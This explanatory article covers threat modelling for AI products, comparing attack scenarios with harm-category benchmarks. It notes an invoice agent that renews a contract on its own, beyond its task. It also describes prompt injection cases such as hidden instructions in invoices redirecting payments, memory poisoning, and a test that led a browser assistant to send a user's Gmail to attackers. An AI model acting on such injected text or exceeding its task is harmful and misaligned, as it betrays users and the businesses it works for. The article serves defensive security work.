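# Threat modelling for AI products: how security teams test realistic attack scenarios instead of harm categories

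## Threat models, harm categories and AI products

Threat modelling is the practice of working out what could go wrong with a system and deciding what to do about it, preferably before the system is finished. It produces a threat model, which is a structured account of what the system must protect, who might attack it, how, and what its makers will do about it. The practice developed in software security, where Microsoft staff did much of the formative work from about 1999 onwards. The things to protect are called assets. Customer data and money are obvious examples, and an AI product's assets should usually include the safety of its users.

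Many companies that build on large language models (the trained networks behind chatbots) instead check the model's answers against a list of harm categories. A harm category is a type of bad output or outcome, such as hate speech or fraud, defined without specifying who causes it or how. *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of more than 200 safety evaluations, most of which tested the model and ignored the setting in which people would use it. Practitioners disagree about which method is the better starting point, and it helps to know the history and vocabulary of each before comparing them.

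### The four questions

Most current threat modelling fits a frame of four questions. Shostack (2024), in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling*, explains why he worded them as he did:

1. What are we working on?
2. What can go wrong?
3. What are we going to do about it?
4. Did we do a good job?

Teams usually answer the first question with a drawing, often a data flow diagram that shows where data enters, where it goes and where it is stored. Adam Shostack, a consultant who spent nearly a decade at Microsoft, chose "working on" over "building" because "building" invites a team to reopen everything it has already finished. The second question is deliberately loose so that executives and engineers, who worry about different things, can both answer it without first arguing over what counts as a threat.

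A team can answer the third question by reducing a risk, removing it, accepting it or passing it to someone else, such as an insurer. Sometimes the best answer is to drop a feature. For example, a sign-up form that collects photographs of identity cards leaves the company with sensitive data to guard, perhaps for no benefit. The risk that remains after the chosen defences are in place is called the residual risk.

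The fourth question, "Did we do a good job?", began as a mechanical check of whether the team had a diagram, found any threats and filed tickets for them. It now also covers whether the work was effective and worth the time. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by a group of practitioners, replaces "good" with "good enough". Shostack sees why that wording appeals to beginners but thinks it distracts from the long run, when a team can check whether penetration tests and incident reports turn up fewer or milder problems.

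The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University gives a worked example of a threat model for a company's AI assistant, which can read, write and send email and access private company data. The attackers know a little about how the assistant works. They send it hidden instructions, it follows them, and the attackers obtain details of the company's finances or plans. Possible defences are to have the assistant ignore malicious instructions in emails and to alert human staff.

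In CSET's other example, a member of the public with no legal training asks a general chatbot for legal advice, gets a false answer, and faces a fine after using it in court. This example has no attacker, so "actor" here means the person or program whose behaviour a test imitates, whether that is an attacker or an ordinary user.

The choice of threat actor determines what a test can find. CSET compares this to a bank hiring people to try to break into its vault. If the bank is worried about burglars, it gives the testers lockpicks and rope. If it is worried about someone persuading a clerk to open the door, it gives them personnel files, and lockpicks would only make them look suspicious.

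### STRIDE, the kill chain and MITRE's catalogues

Shostack, writing while still at Microsoft, recalled that the company used to ask its product teams to brainstorm what could go wrong, and found that brainstorming worked much better with some structure. For that structure it used STRIDE, a mnemonic that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised there in 1999 for six kinds of threat. Each kind of threat violates a property that a secure system should have.

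| Threat | What happens | Property lost | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Someone impersonates a person, site or program | Authentication | A fake site passes for the real one |
| Tampering | Someone changes data or code without permission | Integrity | An intruder alters a message as it crosses a network |
| Repudiation | Someone denies having done something | Non-repudiation | A user disowns an email and no record settles it |
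| Information disclosure | Someone sees data they have no right to see | Confidentiality | A customer list appears on a public website |
| Denial of service | Someone makes a service slow or unavailable | Availability | A flood of requests crashes a website |
| Elevation of privilege | Someone gains powers nobody gave them | Authorisation | An ordinary user becomes an administrator |

Following Microsoft's *Threat modeling framework*, engineers check each element of the data flow diagram in turn, and its interactions with the other elements, for these threats.

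STRIDE has no order in time. For that, security teams turn to the cyber kill chain, which three analysts at the defence company Lockheed Martin adapted from American military targeting doctrine. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, divide an intrusion into seven phases:

1. Reconnaissance: the intruder chooses a target and researches it.
2. Weaponisation: the intruder packs malicious code into something deliverable, such as a PDF.
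3. Delivery: the package reaches the target, for example as an email attachment.
4. Exploitation: the code runs, thanks to a software flaw or a deceived user.
5. Installation: the code leaves a back door, so that access lasts.
6. Command and control: the infected machine contacts the intruder's server, and the intruder can now work inside the network by hand.
7. Actions on objectives: the intruder takes data, does damage or moves on to other machines.

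A defender can stop an attack by blocking any one phase, because the intruder has to get through all of them. Defenders still need more than one barrier, as the paper's example shows. In December the defenders block the delivery of an attack and discover that it relied on a previously unknown software flaw. In March the same intruder exploits the same flaw with a new package and delivery route, and gets past the December block. A later defence stops the attempt. By June the defenders have defences in place from weaponisation through to command and control.

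The kill chain is based on an attacker who wants to install software on someone's machine. Someone who manipulates a language model may need only text and can skip several phases, which is one reason NVIDIA has published a version for AI. The more general term is attack chain, which means the ordered steps an attacker takes from first access to the intended result.

Teams can draw on catalogues of what attackers do to fill in the steps. The best known is ATT&CK, from MITRE, an American non-profit that runs federally funded research centres. MITRE (2026) describes it as a knowledge base of adversary tactics and techniques based on real-world observation. A tactic is what the attacker is trying to achieve at a given point, such as stealing passwords, and a technique is one way of achieving it. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques in the October release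 for company networks.

ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems) is the companion catalogue to ATT&CK for attacks on AI. It began in 2020 as a threat matrix that Microsoft says it compiled with MITRE and 11 other organisations. Of the 16 tactics in the July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), 14 have a direct counterpart in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access, in which the attacker gets some way to query or inspect a model, and AI Attack Staging, in which the attacker prepares the attack, for instance by training a stand-in model to practise on.

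The evidence behind ATLAS is more mixed than the evidence behind ATT&CK. MITRE (2023) bases it partly on demonstrations by researchers and partly on real attacks, including one that caused over $77 million in losses by targeting a tax authority's facial recognition system. ATLAS marks how mature each technique is with labels such as "feasible", "demonstrated" and "realized".

MITRE ATLAS changes quickly. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report monthly releases and more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques from a phase of work that ended in April. Much of that work focused on language models and agents. An agent is an AI product that produces text and also takes actions through tools, such as sending mail or running code.

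### Where harm categories came from

Every threat type in STRIDE concerns a security property. A chatbot that encourages a distressed user to self-harm may violate none of these properties. Microsoft's AI red team distinguishes security failures, which compromise a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, from safety failures, which tend to harm users or society. (A red team imitates attackers or users to find failures before they do damage.) Harm categories developed mainly in safety work.

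Harm categories come from the content rules of social media platforms. Moderators used those rules to decide which posts to take down, under headings such as hate speech, nudity and threats, and companies later trained software to sort posts under much the same headings. When language models began to write fluent text, developers applied these headings to model output. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic paid crowdworkers to talk a model into harmful replies and then tagged transcripts by type of harm. Safety benchmarks made this kind of testing routine. Testers write a fixed set of prompts for each category, run them through the model, grade the replies and report the share that were bad.

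An early published list came with Llama Guard, a model that Meta released in December 2023 to screen both what users send to a chatbot and what the chatbot replies. It had six categories:

- violence and hate
- sexual content
- guns and illegal weapons
- regulated or controlled substances
- suicide and self-harm
- criminal planning

Meta has since replaced the list with longer ones in later versions, but the form has hardly changed. It suits the most common safeguard, training a model to refuse bad requests, because a grader can look at one reply and decide which category it falls under and whether the model should have given it. Scores are easy to compare from one version of a model to the next. Categories are also easy to add, and Wang and colleagues complain that many conference papers on red teaming add new ones, with new benchmarks to match.

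### Model, product and system

Benchmarks test models, but customers rarely use a model on its own. Wang and colleagues at Scale AI, an AI data and evaluation company, distinguish between models, products and systems, which everyday talk about "the AI" does not separate. A model is a neural network trained to perform some behaviour. A product is an application built for a particular use, which people reach through a screen or a programming interface. A system is the product together with its infrastructure, monitoring, engineers, users and anything else outside the product that affects it.

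An AI product is sometimes nearly the same as the model inside it, as with a video generator that customers call directly. A financial analysis agent built on a reasoning model differs much more from its model because it also has data sources, tools and permissions. A model that behaves safely alone can become dangerous once someone connects it to a payment service. A product's operators can also reduce risk by watching for suspicious use and banning the people responsible, which tests of the model alone would not measure.

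### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is the attack that comes up most often against such products. Someone slips instructions into the text a model reads, and the model follows them. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre distinguishes a direct form, where the attacker types the instructions into the chat, from an indirect form, where the instructions are inside content the model has to read, such as a web page, document or email. Microsoft calls the indirect form cross-prompt injection.

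Suppose a cookery website has an assistant whose developers told it to discuss only food. If a visitor tells it to forget that rule and write a poem about trains, and it does, the visitor has carried out a direct prompt injection. Another visitor asks the assistant to summarise a recipe from a blog. The blogger has added a line in white text on a white background, telling any AI that reads the page to end with the word "pineapple". If the summary ends with "pineapple", the blogger has carried out an indirect prompt injection. The visitor did nothing wrong and may never find out why the word appeared.

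Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and a vulnerable program runs them. Programmers solved it with parameterised queries, which keep commands and data separate so that the database never treats a visitor's input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that language models will get an equivalent fix, because a model doesn't distinguish data from instructions and only predicts what comes next in a sequence of text. The NCSC thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully solve the problem.

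### What strains the old method

Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* lists this mixing of instructions and data as one of three properties that make threat modelling harder for AI. Threat modellers normally look for trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one, and put checks there. But a language model receives an outsider's email and the developer's rules in the same stream. Images and audio can also carry instructions.

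The outputs of AI products also vary between runs. Conventional software normally responds the same way to the same input in the same state, so one test is enough, but a language model may refuse a request in one run and grant it in the next. If an attack has a 1 per cent chance of working on each independent try, a tester who tries it fifty times still has about a 60 per cent chance of never seeing it succeed. A threat model for an AI product therefore has to cover a range of behaviour, including rare and severe failures.

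The harm an AI product can do also depends on what actions it can take. A chatbot that can only talk causes harm through the people who read its replies, while an agent with tools can cause harm directly. Two harmless actions can also combine into a harmful one. Wang and colleagues give the example of a sensitive image that is safe to create and save but not to email to the wrong person. If an agent has memory, an attack can unfold over time. Microsoft's red team worked through a case in which an attacker plants malicious instructions in an agent's memory, and the agent later recalls them and leaks data. A tester who read only the agent's reply from when the instructions were planted could easily miss the attack.

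A tester given only the harm category "fraud" might ask a chatbot to write a scam email and note whether it refuses. An attack scenario specifies an actor, their goal and access, the steps they take against a product, and the result. In a fraud scenario, for example, a swindler who can only email a company might hide instructions in an invoice. The finance team's AI assistant reads them and changes a supplier's bank details, and the company pays the supplier's next bill into the swindler's account.

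## Deciding whether to start from attack scenarios or harm categories

Counting how often a finance assistant refuses to write scam emails might take an afternoon, and the same prompts would work on any chatbot. Testing the invoice scenario takes much longer because a team has to set up a dummy payment system and see whether a payment goes through, and the results apply to one product. Few teams have time to run every test, so they have to decide where to start.

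In 2025, researchers at Scale AI and at Carnegie Mellon University separately argued that red teams should start from realistic attackers. Harm categories still have uses that scenarios can't easily replace, but the categories are less reliable than they look.

### The argument for scenarios

Wang and colleagues at Scale AI argue that no single definition of "harmful" suits every product. An assistant for novelists may need to write about crime, while a maths tutor for children probably shouldn't. Laws, cultures and customers also differ, so two well-run products may have contradictory rules. The researchers therefore want red teams to test each product against its own safety specification, which describes what the product should and shouldn't do, and to decide beforehand what counts as a breach.

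A test also needs a believable attacker. Wang and colleagues suggest that a team ask whether the attacker is the user or an outsider, what they want, what resources they have and whether they can keep trying. The answers change what is worth testing. A count of refusals is a poor guide to attacks on either a hosted chatbot or a model whose weights can be downloaded. The operator of a hosted chatbot may notice and ban someone who sends thousands of openly malicious prompts. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights can retrain it, and a little retraining is generally enough to break its safeguards.

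Scores can also mislead because they depend on which attacks the red team tries. If a team tries one jailbreak (a prompt meant to get a model to break its safety rules) and it works, the failure rate is 100 per cent. If the team also tries 99 that don't work, the rate falls to 1 per cent, although the model is the same. Wang and colleagues add that one set of bioweapon instructions may be more serious than a hundred minor breaches of policy.

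A harmful reply may also never lead to harm. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety (2026)* criticises red-teaming exercises that end as soon as harmful content appears, because nobody learns whether a user could use it. An attack scenario has a stated result, such as a transfer of money, so the tester has to continue until that result is achieved or something prevents it.

The paper recommends a change of priorities, but Scale AI's summary of it goes further and says that security teams must model realistic attack scenarios "rather than abstract harm categories". The paper also recommends looking for harms that the specification omits. For example, if a company has no clear policy on hate speech, its product may refuse some hate speech and amplify the rest, and a tester who only checks the specification could miss this. A list of harm categories is one obvious way to find such gaps.

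### Borrowing from cyber red teams

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI red teaming is a specialised branch of cyber red teaming, the older practice of staging attacks on an organisation's computers and networks. An attacker will use whichever part of a product is weakest, so a red team must test both the model and the software around it to imitate a real attacker.

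In their view, cyber red teams have already worked out much of what AI red teams lack. Cyber teams have mature tools and agree rules of engagement with the organisation they are testing. They also routinely do structured threat modelling, partly because red teaming is expensive and they can't test everything. They study the goals and methods of particular kinds of attacker, then look for the weaknesses those attackers are most likely to use.

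AI researchers, by contrast, often pursue small gains in attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's stated goal. Sinha and colleagues criticize some of this work for ignoring easier routes to the same goal. If a web search turns up the same forbidden information, a jailbreak that extracts it from a chatbot may add little danger.

Their main evidence is a comparison of research papers, drawn from an earlier review by several of the same people. It covers 99 papers on AI red teaming and 69 on cyber red teaming, and records which stages of an engagement each group reports. None of the AI papers reported any of these four stages:

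- pre-engagement, when the red team and its host agree goals and limits
- scanning, when the team looks for ways in
- vulnerability analysis, when it works out which weaknesses it could use
- exploitation of ordinary software

All the AI papers reported exploiting an AI component, but none of the cyber papers did. The cyber papers covered the stages of an engagement better.

The gap is striking, but the comparison counts papers and does not observe red teams at work. Academics may publish a new jailbreak without describing how they chose what to test, and many company teams publish little. At least one AI red team does test beyond the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's AI red team scanned the services behind a video-processing application and found an outdated component that an attacker could have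 exploited with a malicious video file to reach internal systems. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the two research communities have different interests, but weaker evidence about what companies do.

Sinha and colleagues also present the opposing view, held by some people, that AI systems differ so much from other software that they need their own kind of red teaming. People who hold this view want separate centres for reporting AI flaws and reward schemes, with their own rules, for those who find them. They worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing quickly.

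Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers don't care whether a weakness is in the AI or the software, and will take the easiest path. Parts that are safe separately can also be unsafe together, so somebody has to test the whole system. This argument is convincing for the swindler with the invoice, but less so for a chatbot that gives bad advice to a grieving user, because that user isn't attacking the system.

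Sinha and colleagues partly concede this elsewhere in their paper. Cyber red teams mainly worry about harm to organisations, such as lost money or reputation, while AI products can also damage people's mental health. Sinha and colleagues recommend that cyber red teams consult psychologists or sociologists when an engagement covers such harms. They also mention AI systems that act against their developers' intentions, where the software is the adversary. Security teams' threat models of disloyal employees are a rough precedent for this.

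### Comparing models by category

Harm categories have an advantage when a company is choosing a model, because the company can send the same prompts to every candidate and compare the results. This is harder with a scenario written for one product.

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested how far such comparisons can be trusted. The study used five benchmarks that all draw their categories from major AI providers' usage policies, and so might seem to measure much the same thing. Each benchmark has its own prompts and scoring method. Khan and Hadfield-Menell ran 13 open models on every set of prompts and scored every reply by all five methods.

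The ForbiddenQuestions benchmark's scorer rated 97 per cent of replies to the benchmark's prompts unsafe, because it treats almost any answer as a failure. The JailbreakBench scorer, which checks for specific harmful details, rated about 12 per cent of replies to the same prompts unsafe.

Rankings were more stable, at least at the extremes. Once Khan and Hadfield-Menell excluded the ForbiddenQuestions scorer, Google's Gemma-2 ranked among the three safest models under every combination of prompts and scorers. Models in the middle moved much more, and one adapted for finance spanned nine of the 13 positions. The benchmarks ranked models similarly for fraud and adult content, but not for privacy, political campaigning or hate.

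The sample was small, and its four standard models have only about seven to nine billion parameters, so the largest current models might rank more consistently. Still, the results suggest that a company can use category scores to rule out a bad model but should be wary of using them to choose between two middling ones. A bank comparing models adapted for finance may well face that choice.

Benchmarks for agents have similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability? (2026)*, an audit of four of them, found that models ranked differently depending on the benchmark. On one, a rule that always answered "unsafe" beat five of the models. A more basic problem, according to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety? (2026)*, is that benchmark designers sometimes assume without justification that their test tasks are linked to real-world harm.

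### Harms without an attacker

Scenario testing can overlook harm that no attacker causes, a weakness that comes from its history. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice (2026)* argues that treating safety as defence against active threats encouraged people to think of harm as something hostile actors impose, and to pay less attention to the everyday vulnerabilities of different users. A harm category such as self-harm avoids this problem because it doesn't specify who or what causes the harm.

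A scenario can also involve a user with no malicious intent, as CSET's example of false legal advice showed. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a test in which Microsoft's AI red team played chatbot users in distress. In conversations of several turns, the testers posed as, among others, someone who had lost a loved one, someone seeking mental health advice and someone who intended to harm themselves. They wanted to know whether the chatbot's replies could leave such a person worse off.

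This test has the same parts as an attack scenario, and the possible result is damage to the user's mental health. The fit is a little awkward because the team's write-up lists "defense evasion" among the tactics, and a bereaved person isn't trying to evade anything. Judging the replies also takes more expertise than checking whether a password leaked. Microsoft's red team has been working with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that give examples of acceptable and risky replies and grade the possible harms by severity.

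Bullwinkel and colleagues think that harmful content is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when someone works to extract it. Yet most AI safety research assumes an attacker. The distressed-user case suggests that a team can correct this and still work from scenarios, provided someone thinks of the distressed user. Someone is more likely to do so if the team has a list of harms that includes "self-harm".

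Other harms are hard to see in any single conversation. Microsoft's red team also tested an image generator for gender bias, using prompts that mentioned people such as a secretary and a boss without giving their genders. It sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. One picture of a male boss with a female secretary proves very little, because any harm comes from the pattern across images. Testers can describe who typed the prompt in a scenario, but they still need to measure a rate over many images, as in a benchmark.

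### Effects on society

Wang and colleagues discuss a related objection to their own position under the heading "static harm research". If red teams judge each product by its own specification, they have to accept that some developers will choose much more permissive rules than others. A product could follow its specification perfectly and still be bad for society. People who study whether AI products are bad for society should therefore choose a set of harm definitions deliberately, perhaps based on an industry standard, and document how products violate it.

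They reply that this would move researchers from studying model behaviour that others can replicate to making moral judgements. What counts as harmful depends on context, people disagree about it, and legal definitions and common beliefs may not settle it.

That is a fair warning about how hard the work is, but the work is still necessary. A specification also contains moral judgements, usually made by the company selling the product. Wang and colleagues themselves give the example of a company that benefits from an addictive product that may be unhealthy for some vulnerable users. Such a company could write a specification that its product would pass. Regulators and researchers need some categories that the company didn't choose, and they should openly explain their choices.

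### When the list is too general

A list of harms meant to cover every product may be hard to apply to a particular one. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) discusses the complaint that popular lists of harms are too general for most red-teaming jobs because norms and values differ between settings.

One complaint about in-house teams is that they miss harms. They may know too much about the product they are testing, they may prefer the developer's categories to ones that users would choose, or their members may be too alike. These problems affect scenarios as well, since a team that can't imagine a certain kind of user won't write a scenario about one.

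Kennedy and colleagues propose public exercises as a remedy. Several of these researchers work for Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that helped run the three exercises they describe. One enrolled 457 people, whose tasks included trying to make a meal planner give harmful food advice. In another, at a security conference in October 2024, participants attacked office software under six risk categories from a US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) list and were asked to judge whether the list was useful.

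The organisers never published the full report of the conference exercise. *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, an article in The Decoder based on WIRED's reporting, says that participants found 139 new ways around the products' safeguards and that some of the categories were too vague to be useful. This is second-hand evidence about one list, but it is consistent with the complaint.

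Narrowing a harm category slightly may not help much. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote five real sets of red-teaming instructions into 45 versions. An AI attacker used these to launch 22,500 attacks on five models. The broadest versions named only a type of harm, such as physical harm. Others named a subtype, such as loss of life, and the most specific added a particular danger, such as instructions for making a named poison.

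The broadest and the most specific instructions both produced more successful attacks than those in between. Instructions also produced more successful attacks when they included examples, and fewer when they explicitly defined harm. Feffer and colleagues point out that instructions limit which harms testers can find, so a team should publish its instructions with its results.

The experiment doesn't directly compare categories with scenarios, because even its most specific instructions named a harm without describing an actor with particular access and a plan. Human testers might also respond differently. But the experiment gives a team some reason to keep its first exploration broad and its later tests very specific, and to avoid spending long on subcategories.

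### How red teaming and benchmarking help each other

Bullwinkel and colleagues distinguish red teaming from safety benchmarking. Benchmarks measure harms that are already defined. Red teaming takes much more human effort, but it can find new kinds of harm and problems that depend on how people use a particular product. At Microsoft, teams other than the red team run the benchmarks.

Microsoft's red team wanted to know what a scammer could do with a more persuasive model. The team jailbroke a model, gave it a scamming objective and information about persuasion techniques, and connected it to speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. This produced a proof of concept for an automated scammer that could talk to its victim. A benchmark that only asked models to write scam emails would not have tested most of this system.

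Once a red team has found such a problem, developers or researchers can turn it into a benchmark and check later models for it with little effort. They have begun to do this with the results of public exercises. Kennedy and colleagues report that a challenge in Singapore, which covered bias in nine countries and languages, produced data for building new benchmarks. NIST, the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Gray Swan analysed a public competition to hijack 13 frontier models, and NIST expects such data to improve later security tests.

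A poor benchmark score in one harm category can also give a red team a reason to write more scenarios about it. A good score is less informative, because the benchmark may not include the users, tools or attackers that matter to the product. NIST (2025) piloted a combination of model testing, red teaming and field testing that used both expert annotators' judgements and human testers' perceptions.

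### Choosing a starting point

A company should usually start from scenarios if its product can take actions or read private data. The damage then depends on who can reach the product and what it can do, which a list of bad outputs doesn't cover. The company can then use a list of harm categories to find scenarios it missed. For a general chatbot with no tools, it makes more sense to start with broad category tests and then write scenarios for the most serious harms, including some with ordinary users.

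| Product or question | Start from | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Which model should we build on? | Categories | Every candidate gets the same prompts, which is enough to rule out the worst |
| Has an update made the model less safe? | Categories | The team can repeat the old test, if it keeps the same prompts and scorer |
| An agent that handles email, payments or company records | Scenarios | The harm depends on access and on a series of actions |
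| A product with unusual rules, such as a tutor for children or a tool for novelists | Scenarios based on its specification | A general list may forbid too much or too little |
| A general chatbot for the public | Both | Categories give breadth, and scenarios test long conversations with particular users |
| An image generator that may reinforce stereotypes | Both | An ordinary user triggers the harm, but it only shows up over many images |
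| A model with a new ability, such as better persuasion | Scenarios, then a benchmark | Existing benchmarks may not cover the harm |
| How does a type of AI product affect society? | Categories | The standard has to come from outside the company |

A team can also make this choice by accident when it picks a testing tool. CSET reviewed 23 red-teaming resources and found that benchmark-style tools come with a fixed threat model, while more flexible ones leave testers to supply their own data and often their own code. For example, a tool that checks whether outsiders can trick an office assistant into emailing company secrets won't fully show whether the assistant might destroy digital infrastructure on its own while working for an honest employee.

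## Mapping the product, its assets and its trust boundaries

The swindler's invoice is dangerous only because the finance assistant can read invoices and change bank details. Before security teams can write scenarios like this one, they have to know what their product can read, what it can do and whose text reaches it, so they draw a map of the product.

The example assistant is an invented product for office workers. It reads an employee's email, searches the company's shared documents, keeps a memory of earlier conversations and can send mail in the employee's name. Its makers rent the language model from an outside provider. They wrote some of the other software themselves and took the rest from open-source projects.

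### Assets and "never do" limits

In guidance from February 2026, Microsoft advises teams to list their assets before they think about attacks. To familiar assets such as databases and passwords, it adds several for AI products, namely users' safety, their trust in the product's output, and the integrity of the product's instructions, working data and actions. Microsoft warns that teams often under-protect abstract assets such as trust and correctness, although failures there do the most lasting damage.

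People outside the company can be assets too. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers et al., 2026) models a developer who runs a small booking website and uses OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, to answer customers' emails. It lists seven assets, including the customer database, the assistant's memory and the customers themselves. The assistant can write to customers in the developer's name, so an attacker who took control of it could trick them into giving up their passwords.

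After listing the assets, a team can decide what the product should never do, which Microsoft wants settled early. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody gave it the job of signing contracts. A team that only listed the systems the agent can reach would miss this problem.

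"Never do" limits are most useful when a tester can check them. "Never follow malicious instructions" is a poor limit, because testers would have to agree on what counts as following one, and no current model can promise it anyway. The example assistant's makers choose outcomes instead:

- It never sends the contents of a company document outside the company unless the employee has approved that message and its recipient.
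- It never shows an employee a document that they couldn't open themselves.
- It never agrees to a contract or a payment.
- It never deletes mail or changes who can see a file.

If a team can't defend a feature without unacceptable harm to the people involved, Microsoft advises it to rethink the feature.

### Prompt assembly

The map can be an ordinary data flow diagram. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling* uses circles for processes, parallel lines for data stores, arrows for data flows and rectangles for people or outside systems, and adds trust boundaries. AI products need the same symbols but have more parts to draw. Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling* lists prompt construction, memory, tools, external data and the points that require human approval.

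Prompt construction, or prompt assembly, is easy to forget because users never see it. Suppose an employee asks the example assistant, "What does the supplier want?" The assistant then works roughly like this:

1. A program called the prompt builder fetches the developers' instructions, the employee's question, the supplier's recent emails, some passages from shared documents and a few notes from memory.
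2. It joins all of this into one long text, adds descriptions of the available tools and sends it to the model.
3. The model replies with an answer or with a request to use a tool, such as a document search.
4. If the model requested a tool, another program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model reads everything again.

By step 2, a stranger's email is in the same text as the developers' rules. Microsoft therefore treats prompt assembly as a separate security boundary, and treats any point where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default. For each piece of text that enters the prompt, the team should record who could have written it, what happens to it before it gets there and whether the product keeps it. Summaries need particular care because if the assistant saves a summary of a stranger's email to memory, it may later look like the assistant's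 own note.

A second boundary lies at step 4, where the model's output turns into an action. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agent source code, splits STRIDE's "tampering" into two categories for this reason. Hostile text first crosses into the prompt, where the prompt builder handles it. It later crosses into execution, where different code decides which tool to run, so a check at one crossing does not protect the other.

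A single box labelled "tools" in a diagram often hides several components. Many products connect to tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) divides an MCP setup into five components: the application, the model, the tool server, the external data stores and the server that grants permissions.

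Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) shows how a map can guide testing. Perplexity hired the security company to test Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant, before its launch. The testers divided the product into two trust zones, the user's computer and Perplexity's servers, and found that the assistant's tools for fetching pages, controlling the browser and searching its history moved data between them. They built web pages that exploited those paths. When a user asked the assistant to summarise one of the pages, it sent the user's Gmail messages to the testers' server. Trail of Bits sells this kind of work and doesn't compare its results with those of testers who had no map.

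### The ordinary software around the model

Microsoft's video-processing case, mentioned earlier, shows why the map should include a product's non-AI parts. The outdated component that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe was FFmpeg, a widely used open-source program for handling video. The old version had a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an attacker make a server send requests on their behalf, including to internal addresses that outsiders can't reach.

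An attacker only had to upload the malicious video to read details of internal resources in the service's response, and might then gain further privileges in the system. The application's owners updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment with no network access. Testing the model's answers could not have found the flaw, because the model played no part in the attack.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite an attack on the connection between a chatbot and its user. Researchers could accurately reconstruct encrypted replies from GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot using the lengths of the pieces in which they arrived. *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in a locally installed agent that let an attacker run code on a user's machine after one click. Some of the new software that companies had built to make agents possible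 contained familiar kinds of bugs. Neither attack involved the model's behaviour.

### The example assistant's map

The makers of the example assistant draw the diagram and then turn it into a table. Each element's trust level depends on who can write the text or files that reach it.

| Element | Data it handles | Trust level | Assets at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | The employee's questions and the assistant's replies, including web images that load automatically | Fairly high for questions, though employees paste in outside text; low for replies | Employees' safety and trust, private data |
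| Mailbox connection | Incoming and stored email | Low: anyone with the address can write to it | Private correspondence, the mailbox password |
| Attachment converter | PDFs and other files, which it turns into text | Low: outsiders supply the files | The company's server and whatever it can reach |
| Document search | Shared files | Mixed: all staff and some contractors can edit them | Confidential documents |
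| Memory | Notes from earlier conversations | As low as the least trusted text behind each note | Correctness of later answers and actions |
| Prompt builder | The developers' instructions and all of the text above | Trusted code that handles untrusted text | Integrity of the instructions |
| Language model | The finished prompt | Its output deserves no more trust than the least trusted text in the prompt | Correctness of answers, private data sent to the provider |
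| Send-mail tool | Recipients and text chosen by the model | Trusted code acting on untrusted requests | Integrity of actions, the employee's reputation |
| Approval screen | Draft messages | High, if the employee reads them | Control over what leaves the company |
| Logs | Full prompts and replies | Restricted to support staff, but full of outside text | Private data, evidence after an incident |

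A team is most likely to misjudge the trust levels for memory and the model. The contents of both can come from a stranger's email, but they look safe on a diagram because they are inside the company's own system.

### What maps usually leave out

The most common mistake is to map the design document instead of the product. Microsoft warns that threat modelling only works on the system as it actually operates, and that AI systems tend to fail between components, where people have assumed a control without enforcing it.

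Suppose the example assistant's design document includes an approval screen for every outgoing message. An engineer who spends a day with the running product finds that quick replies, which a developer added after the design review, go out without approval in existing email threads. The engineer also finds two behaviours that the design document doesn't mention: the chat window loads web images automatically, and the logs keep whole prompts, including private emails.

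In the OpenClaw case, Van hamme and colleagues considered a sandbox, a sealed environment that stops programs inside it from reaching the network. It blocked one way of sending out stolen data, but the assistant's messaging tool ran outside it. The assistant could also put customer records into the web address of an image, which the developer's chat app would fetch automatically, sending the records to whoever owned the address. A map showing only the assistant and its sandbox would have missed both routes.

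Another mistake is to trust everything inside a boundary. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026) divides a healthcare system into eight trust zones, treats flows between zones as possible attack paths and assumes that flows within a zone are secure. This assumption saves a lot of work in conventional software. In the example assistant, though, the memory and the prompt builder would probably share a zone, and a malicious note could pass from one to the other without anyone examining it. Data also spreads further than people expect. Li and colleagues mention that sensitive information can end up in tool outputs, workspace files, memory entries and automatic messages from other services.

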